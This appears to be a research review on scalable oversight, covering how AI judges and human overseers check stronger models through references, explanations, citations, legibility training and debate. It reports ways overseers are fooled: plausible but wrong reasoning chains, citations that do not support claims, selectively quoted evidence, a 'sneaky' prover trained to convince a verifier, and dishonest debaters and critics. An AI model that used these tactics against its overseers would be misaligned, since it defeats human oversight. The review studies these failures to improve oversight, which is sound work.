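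A judge may also disregard a reference that contradicts what it has learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 judges to grade only by agreement with the reference. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the false reference. On science questions where the replacement was a random term of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. When the false reference was plausible, it fell less, to 77.1%.

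Reasoning helped some judges follow the reference. In the random-replacement test, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3% without thinking, but from 99.0% to 85.2% with thinking. GPT-5 lost just over two points. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the drop on questions about well-known and obscure entities from 27 to 16 points, but increased the drop on science questions from 49 to 66 points.

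Outside this experiment, it would often be sensible for a judge to ignore a false reference. But a judge might also reject a true reference because its own information is out of date, for example after a dose cap has been revised. The results from Lee and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because judges followed the reference more closely on facts that change quickly. They followed it least on long-established facts, which are less likely to need updating. A missing fact may still be easier to fix than a false belief, because the new information doesn't contradict anything the judge already believes.

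### Checking by a different model of the same size

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* gives a reason to be careful about ranking judges by strength and choosing the strongest available, as the results so far might suggest doing. In its experiments, one open model answers a question, and the researchers measure the probability that a second model, the verifier, assigns to the words of the answer. They treat an answer with low probability as likely to be wrong. The verifier does no reasoning and gives no verdict.

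They score this signal by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer surprises the verifier more than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, the score rose with the verifier's lead in accuracy over the answering model, with a correlation of +0.63. Pairs of verifier and answering model averaged 0.78 when the lead was large and 0.59 when it was small. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, the correlation was +0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with this few pairs. The best results on MMLU came from pairing models of about the same size but from different families. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the correlation was −0.22, also not significant.

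Models of the same size can differ in ability. In one of the best MMLU pairs, Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B and scored 0.90, but Qwen-7B was also 15 points more accurate at answering the questions itself. A bigger lead did not consistently help, though, since some pairs with a lead of 6 points did as well as pairs with a lead of 47.

A verifier is useful if it can correctly answer questions that the answering model gets wrong, and its overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those it can answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and two verifiers each answer 70 correctly. The first verifier is right on all 60 questions the model got right and on 10 others. The second is right on 42 of those 60 and on 28 of the other 40. The first can therefore correct 10 of the model's 40 errors and the second can correct 28, although the second has no good basis for confirming 18 of the model's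 correct answers.

Models from different families may have learned different things, which would explain the MMLU result. But when the facts are rare, choosing a checker from a different family does not make up for its lack of knowledge. On TriviaQA, where the answer can be any name or date, two models of similar size probably lack many of the same obscure facts. When Mistral-7B answered and Qwen-7B, whose accuracy differed by only one point, checked its answers, the signal scored 0.42, which is worse than chance.

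The study also suggests that a judge model can contain information about an answer's correctness that its verdict doesn't reflect. Asking the verifier directly whether an MMLU answer was correct gave an average score of 0.52, close to chance, while measuring its surprise at the same answers (how low a probability it assigned them) gave 0.75. Some wrong verdicts that seem to show missing knowledge may therefore come from a failure to use stored knowledge. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a more capable judge may be better at using its stored knowledge in its verdicts.

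When the researchers had the verifier produce its own answer and compared the two, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.90 on GSM8K but only from 0.749 to 0.756 on MMLU. This fits the pattern of large gains in mathematics and small ones on knowledge. But the GSM8K answers included written reasoning, while an MMLU answer can be a single letter, so the amount of extra work the verifier did differed between the two.

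In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the results apply to checking by peers or stronger models. They do not show whether using a verifier from a different model family helps when the verifier is clearly weaker than the model it checks.

### What share of judge errors is knowledge-bound

Premise 1 is that most overseer errors are knowledge-bound. A judge's failure on a hard question doesn't show whether missing knowledge caused it. One question in the *No Free Labels* data concerns a company that buys equipment for $10 million, expects it to last five years, and revalues it at $12 million after one year. The company should first deduct a year's depreciation of $2 million, leaving $8 million, and then record a revaluation gain of $4 million. Under international accounting rules, a gain like this normally goes to an equity reserve and does not count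 as profit.

The large improvement from references shows that the judges lacked the solution, but it doesn't show whether they lacked a fact. Suppose a strong model reports a gain of $2 million as profit, and the judge accepts it. The judge may lack the rule for where the gain belongs, have the rule but fail to apply it, or fail to deduct the depreciation. Any of these errors would put the question in the "could not answer" column of the earlier table. A human reference would correct all of them, because the references in that study contain the full working as well as the final answer.

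Comparing a judge's errors with and without thinking gives a rough limit on how many come from missing facts. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, the 4B judge misjudged 22.9% of mathematics and code items without thinking and 3.9% with it. Thinking removed a net 83% of the errors, so most of them cannot have come from missing facts, and Premise 1 is false for this judge on these items.

Thinking removed a smaller share of the errors on the other types of item, 47% on hard chat items and 22% on safety items, so missing knowledge could explain more of the errors there. On safety items, the rubric removed 71% of the errors. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that missing information caused most of a judge's errors. However, a rubric lists standards to apply rather than facts about the world, and it may also have helped by giving the judge an orderly way to check each response.

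Errors that remain after thinking can have causes other than missing knowledge. A 4B judge may still reason badly or favor a certain style, and some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Some of the errors that thinking removes may also have come from bias, or from facts the judge could recall only after thinking, rather than from poor reasoning.

None of these studies measures the share directly. To do so, researchers could collect a judge's wrong verdicts and rerun each case with more thinking, with the missing fact, and with both. The fact would have to leave the solution out, so in the dosage example they would tell the judge that the cap is 60 mg per kg but not that the recommendation exceeds it. If the judge misses the overdose without the cap, however long it thinks, but catches it once given the cap, the error was knowledge-bound. If more thinking alone is enough, the judge already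 had the knowledge it needed. Cases that require both would need a separate category.

Such an experiment would still give a different share for each judge and each set of questions. Researchers would also have to decide which facts are needed, and this is much harder for a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis than for a dose cap. The existing results show that an overall figure could mislead, because thinking corrected most of the 4B judge's errors on mathematics and code but left most of its safety errors uncorrected.

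## Experiments in which the strong model explains its answer or cites sources

In Krumdick and colleagues' study, giving judges a correct reference answer compensated for most of what they didn't know. Overseers seldom have such a reference, and the strong model may be the only one that has the missing fact. Researchers have therefore tested whether judges do better when the model explains its answer or cites sources.

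### Assertions, derivations and evidence

A strong model can give a judge an assertion, a derivation or a pointer to evidence. In the dosage example, "the daily cap is 60 mg per kg" is an assertion. The calculation that multiplies this cap by a child's weight of 16 kg to get 960 mg a day is a derivation. A link to the page of the prescribing information that states the cap is a pointer to evidence.

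When the model only asserts a fact, the judge can rely on it only if the judge already has some reason to believe the model. Showing the reasoning step by step can prevent errors caused by the judge's limited reasoning, because the judge has to follow the steps but not find them. It helps less with errors caused by missing knowledge, since any outside fact the reasoning starts from is still only asserted. Citing a source can prevent those errors, provided that the judge can open and understand the source and has grounds to trust it.

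*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested something close to bare assertion by showing people a model's two candidate answers to 122 low-confidence questions. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5 points, and people adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not. Oversight depends most on rejecting wrong answers, and seeing the candidate answers did not clearly help people do that.

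### Judges who read the model's reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave AI judges either an answer alone or the answer with the chain of thought behind it. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. The judges had to reply immediately with "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

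The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Only 23% of these answers were right. The percentages are calculated from the error rates that Tu and colleagues report.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
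| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

When Qwen3-8B was the judge, reading the reasoning lowered Aksu's ratio β/α (the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones) from 1.7 to 1.1, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the ratio rose from 3.2 to 7.4, although the judge was now sure of little more than half of the right answers.

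One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is (the correct answer is Lisa Stelly). Qwen3-8B put the song on the wrong album, then wrote that it believed the girl was a fan named Amanda Kessel. The album error gives a judge reason to doubt the answer only if the judge knows the band's albums. Otherwise, the judge has nothing to check. On questions like this, a chain of thought consists mostly of further assertions, even if it reads like a derivation.

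Strong judges also did badly when the reasoning came from a stronger model. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12% and 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong. This is worrying for oversight, where the model being judged is supposed to be stronger than the judge.

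Judges accepted more wrong answers when shown the reasoning even in mathematics, where reasoning should be easier to use because a judge can check most steps without outside facts. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 84% with it. GPT-4o accepted 1% without it and 9% with it. Both judges could read the working but had to reply without first working through it. The judges in the ProcessBench experiments did reason first, and they found many of the errors in worked solutions. So a derivation probably helps mostly when the judge uses computation to check it.

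Results on easy questions can hide the problem. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B judged 75% of answers correctly without seeing the reasoning and 95% when it saw the reasoning. But 94% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done about as well.

In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each chain of thought, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 49% of all answers without the statements, 18% with them at the start, and 39% with them at the end. Since the statements were irrelevant, GPT-4o's verdicts must have depended partly on how smoothly the reasoning read.

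### People who question the model or do their own research

People can ask follow-up questions and look things up, which the judges in that study could not do. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this is enough, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of the four right. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

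Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than the other half's (73% against 69%), but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs replication.

Participants beat the model's original answer in 72 cases. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

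In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and could consult outside sources. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. For one Lojban translation, the list suggested finding the exact meanings of "klaku" (cry) and "krixa" (scream), the two words that distinguished the options.

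People got 74% right without the list and 73% with it, so after hours of research they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The list may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation. Offering some participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent it.

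Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, so the group is too small and varied to show that the explanations lowered accuracy. But it does show that a good researcher with a search engine could find the facts, and that most people who had the model's explanation didn't find or use them.

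### Explanations compared with passages from the source

If people mostly use an explanation to confirm an answer, they might do better with the evidence alone. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by having 162 people check answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs that a search algorithm picked, and the third had an explanation from a language model.

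| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it and the 30% error rate. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because explanations also led people to accept more of the right answers. But that offset depends on most answers being right. If half had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have made 82% of verdicts correct with the full article and 69% with an explanation.

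Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify each answer, so their result applies best to a model that argues for its answer whether or not the answer is right. Even with this instruction, the model sometimes wrote that a wrong answer was wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with a model meant to be accurate. This fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. People who saw different parts of this output then checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checking model had low confidence.

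When people saw only search results and quotations, they were right on 79% of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71% unaided. On the sentences it had misjudged, they scored 64%, against 62% unaided. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they scored 86% where it was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Quotations alone were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

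When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after people from the same pool had gained practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fact-checker's full output, which included its confidence, lowered accuracy. The quotations may have helped mainly by saving inexperienced people a search they later learned to do themselves.

These results fit earlier research. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports that in studies where people and AI performed about equally well, explanations seemed to increase reliance on both right and wrong predictions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared explanations with retrieved passages for fact-checking and found that people relied too much on convincing but wrong explanations.

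### Whether cited sources support the claims

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web and collect passages to support its answers. They did this partly so that raters could judge the answers' accuracy from the passages, without doing difficult research of their own. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

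In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations. They constrained the model so that any quotation it gave had to appear word for word in the source. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80% of the questions it did answer.

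Current systems write long reports with dozens of citations, but the cited pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

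When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 90% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a judge who only glances at the cited page would miss the decline.

Other measurements of citation support are higher. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) also checks whether cited pages support the claims, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark's scores range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Scoring differences explain at least some of the gap. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the evaluator was uncertain, and they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every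 uncited sentence before it.

A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through research systems whose AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembled the report. In about 31% of these, the agent's notes did not fully support the claim. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the claim relied on. However, a judge who does not know the fact can check a true claim with the wrong citation no more easily than an invented one.

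### How a genuine quotation can mislead

A citation can pass all these checks and still mislead. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and thoroughness as the share of supporting sources that the answer cites for that statement. Neither measure counts sources that contradict the statement.

Suppose a drug's prescribing information caps the daily dose at 60 mg per kg and two paragraphs later halves that cap for children with kidney disease. A model recommends 900 mg a day for a 16 kg child with kidney disease and quotes the first cap. The quotation is exact, the source is authoritative, and the dose is below the 960 mg that the first cap would allow, but the limit for this child is 480 mg. A judge who reads only the quotation has no reason to suspect that the dose is too high.

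Models sometimes drop context this way by accident. Hirsch and colleagues checked whether word-for-word extracts still meant what they did in the full document. In the two systems that used such extracts, 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts had lost necessary context. These systems were not trying to mislead, so the rate could be much higher for a model with an incentive to persuade.

A model can also choose which documents to cite. Suppose 20 trials test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one trial finds a benefit. If the model cites only a trial that did, the judge can confirm every figure in it and still wrongly conclude that the drug works. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and suggest that debate might help.

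Reading a whole document gives people the context that an excerpt may omit, but it doesn't show them relevant documents they weren't given. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the full article helped most with answers that listed or summarised several points. On these, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They also did better than people with three paragraphs, but not significantly.

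### Expert knowledge with no page to cite

Some expert knowledge comes from experience with many cases and has never been written down. A translator may know that a sentence sounds rude even though every word is correct, and no dictionary entry will confirm this. A model could have learned the same thing from thousands of conversations, even if nobody in them stated it. The model can produce examples, but a judge who doesn't speak the language can't tell whether they are typical.

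Rewarding citations could discourage models from using knowledge that nobody has written down. The raters for GopherCite had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any extra information to be convinced. A correct answer based on unwritten knowledge would fail this test, as would an invented answer.

A judge can instead look at the model's track record. If native speakers have already rated 200 other sentences, the judge can compare the model's judgments with theirs. Close agreement gives the judge a reason to believe the model's next assertion without a source. But this works only if the new sentence resembles the old ones and the model doesn't behave differently when nobody can check its answer.

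### Training models to write answers that judges can check

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning more legible, meaning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions and repeated the process.

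During training, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, but such a model was more accurate than the helpful prover.

Results from Tu and colleagues suggest that this is still a problem. They note that developers typically train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, without supervising the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote reasoning that judges found convincing whether or not it was right, which is closer to what the sneaky prover learned to do.

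Legibility training is best suited to errors in reasoning. A mathematical solution contains nearly everything needed to check it, so clearer writing makes mistakes easier to find. But a clearly written claim about a chemist's birthday is no easier to check than a confusing one. For questions of fact, the equivalent would be rewarding the model for citing a source that the judge can open and that settles the question. The verifier would also have to read the rest of the source, or the model could learn to choose misleading quotations.

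### Judges who override the facts they are given

Lee and colleagues' experiments with false references suggest that a judge may not use the right fact even when it is given that fact. In one case, the false reference and the answer both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge still marked the answer incorrect.

The judges could follow a reference when it did not conflict with their own answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the true reference with a wrong answer that the judge had given, the judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the true reference. Accuracy fell further when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, perhaps because the judges had stronger beliefs about famous people. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better at following the reference.

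Firmer instructions helped only partly. On science questions with random false references, they reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 49 to 34 percentage points. A majority vote over several chains of reasoning was about as harmful as the single chain described earlier, but it reduced the loss from 22 to 12 points when the false references were plausible.

These judges were too slow to accept what they were given, whereas many of the judges in the study by Tu and colleagues were too quick, perhaps because of what the judges already believed. Lee and colleagues selected questions on which each judge's own answer conflicted with the false reference, while the weak judges in Tu and colleagues' study often knew little about the question. A judge may therefore be easiest to persuade on the questions it knows least about and hardest to correct when it is confident in a wrong answer.

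## Debate experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

A judge who hears from only one model has to find the flaws in its argument alone, and judges given explanations or citations often miss them. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point them out. In theory this can leave the judge with a single fact to check, but a judge who can't check that fact can be deceived by a skilled enough liar. How much debate helps in practice therefore depends on how well the debaters lie and how well the judges can check their claims.

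### Judges who cannot read the text

Early experiments ensured that judges knew less than the debaters by hiding a text from them. Two debaters read a story of several thousand words and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, and could tell which quotations were genuine.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

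Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Weaker AI models answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without the story or any help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

An opponent can help the judge by quoting what the other side leaves out. In the earlier example of the child with kidney disease, an opponent who had read the whole page could quote the paragraph that halves the maximum dose, and the judge wouldn't need medical training to see that it changes the answer.

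Kenton and colleagues extended the design to two more tasks with hidden articles, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also beat answering without the article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it read the article, so the judges were capable of using the missing information, and debate gave them only part of it.

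### Fact-checks that made a judge worse

A 2026 experiment used invented worlds so that no judge could know anything about them from training. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a fictional continent, then debated 106 questions three times each. The questions required several facts to answer. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a power called the Ossene Compact.

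The judge was either the same 70B model or an 8B model. It saw only the debate, but in some conditions it could also submit a limited number of statements to a fact-checker. The fact-checker was another copy of the 70B model that had the description and reported whether the description supported, contradicted or did not address each statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

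| Fact-checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A perfect liar could have held a judge without fact-checks to 50% accuracy, so these debaters were far from perfect liars. One debate suggests why. The honest debater said the blockade had forced the Compact to develop iron smelting, that it soon made more iron than it had made bronze, and that its rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepted the iron output figures but called them misleading, and dismissed the lost tolls as temporary. The judge therefore had to weigh facts that both sides accepted, which is much easier than deciding whose facts to believe. The experiment also did not measure how often the judge would have guessed right without a debate, so the judge may have chosen some correct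 answers because they sounded more plausible.

Fact-checks made both judges worse in two ways. In about 60% of the cases where the 70B judge went from right to wrong, the fact-checker had rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge checked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have returned that the text did not address the statement. It returned "no", which counted against the honest debater.

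About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of a different kind. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then treated this as evidence for that debater's conclusion. In the blockade debate, for instance, a judge might confirm that the Compact had lost its supply of tin and conclude that its economy had weakened, although the switch to iron had more than made up for the loss.

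The 70B judge also had little to gain from fact-checks. Without them it was wrong in only 6 of 318 debates, so checking could correct at most 6 verdicts but could make 312 correct ones wrong. With two checks it was wrong in 30. The result for twenty checks doesn't show that they are better than none. It comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with the 1.9% error rate seen without checks would get all 39 right nearly half the time.

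In the protocols behind the debate theorems, the debaters lead the judge to the claim that needs checking. Here the judge chose which statements to check and interpreted the replies itself. A judge who knows little about a subject is likely to do both badly, so access to the facts may help only if the debate also identifies which fact matters.

### Judges who see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their other tasks, which included exam questions, graduate-level science, logic and school mathematics. Judges in these tasks could therefore lack facts, skill or both.

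Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with answering alone, judging a debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, as well as Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters. The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant.

Judges did no better after three rounds of argument than after one. Asking them to reason step by step before the verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they replaced the debaters' reasoning with worse reasoning of their own. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024 that lacked the training in long reasoning that later models received, so this result may not hold for current judges.

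A fairer comparison lets the stronger model choose its side. With this choice, judges in consultancy accepted the model's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. That increase in rejected right answers is probably acceptable for an overseer whose main task is to catch a strong model's mistakes.

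### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied more recent models on problems that the judge could see in full. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

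The experimenters used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. They could easily mark both kinds of answer, because a program has to pass hidden tests and a grid has to match the solution exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only about 41 out of 100 because it scores zero on recognising wrong answers.

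The table's last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict did some checking of their own. Claude Opus rated this from the transcripts, and nobody tested its ratings against human ratings.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
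| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate produced large gains in three pairs and no detectable gain in the other two. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. As the judge, Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% of Opus 4.6's wrong answers after consultancy and about 47% after debate.

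Every debater had a verification advantage, including in the two pairs that showed no gain, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help. In the pairs where debate did help, the critic was better at classifying the proposer's answers than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add.

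Judges in the successful pairs also kept doing their own checks when a critic was present, while judges in the other pairs checked less and more often just summarised what the critic had said. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

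A judge needs to check objections because critics sometimes make them up. Critics objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, often after tracing the code incorrectly. On the grid puzzles, they objected to correct answers in less than 2% of debates, perhaps because it is harder to invent a plausible rule that fits several examples.

The two conditions cannot be separated, because there were only five pairs and each met both or neither. Part of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B a simpler prompt, its performance after consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. More text from the proposer's side did not substitute for a critic, since adding a second consultant did not significantly help this judge and made Qwen3-4B worse.

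A single message from the critic produced nearly all of the benefit. Removing the later exchange changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs. This may not hold when developers train models to debate, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra turn helped more with a weaker judge.

These results also depend on the critic aiming for the correct answer. It was free to agree or disagree, and judges scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. A judge that follows its critic this closely would be vulnerable to a critic with an incentive to mislead it.

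### A faulty tree-building program

One programming problem shows what a judge can check once it knows where to look. The problem involves trees, structures in which every point except the root hangs from one parent. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. Given two numbers, $n$ and $s$, the program must build a tree of $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or report that none exists.

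The proposer's program rejected any case where $s$ was less than $n$. This test is too lenient. The root's subtree contains all $n$ points, and each of the other $n-1$ subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is

$$n + (n-1) = 2n-1.$$

A tree of three points has a total of at least 5, so if someone asks for one with a total of 3, the program should report that none exists. Instead it answers "Yes" and prints a tree whose total is 5.

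When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the program, it worked through the examples in the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. After the debate, it worked out that the total had to be at least $2n-1$, traced the program with $n=3$ and $s=3$, and rejected the program. This check requires no outside facts, so the first verdict was a reasoning-bound error.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, says that the critic pointed to the bound and gave a failing case. But in the full transcript in their paper, the critic's official position was that the program was correct. Its first speech opened with what looks like private reasoning, in which it derived the bound and noticed that the program might fail. It then recalled an instruction not to change its position and argued that the program was correct.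 The judge ruled against both models.

The judge probably took the idea from the critic's stray working, although it chose its own test case. The example shows that a weak judge can use a hint to devise a decisive test, but not that a critic will offer such a hint, since this critic argued against what it had found. If the working had been hidden, the judge would have seen two models agree that a faulty program was correct.

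### People as judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already held views on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources that the judges could not see.

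Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Consultancy did badly mainly because the consultant was wrong about half the time. The detailed results imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the correct answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would reach about 75% accuracy, higher than with debate. But they would still accept most of the consultant's wrong answers. So debate is most valuable to an overseer who doesn't know how reliable the model is, or who cares more about catching its errors than about overall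 accuracy.

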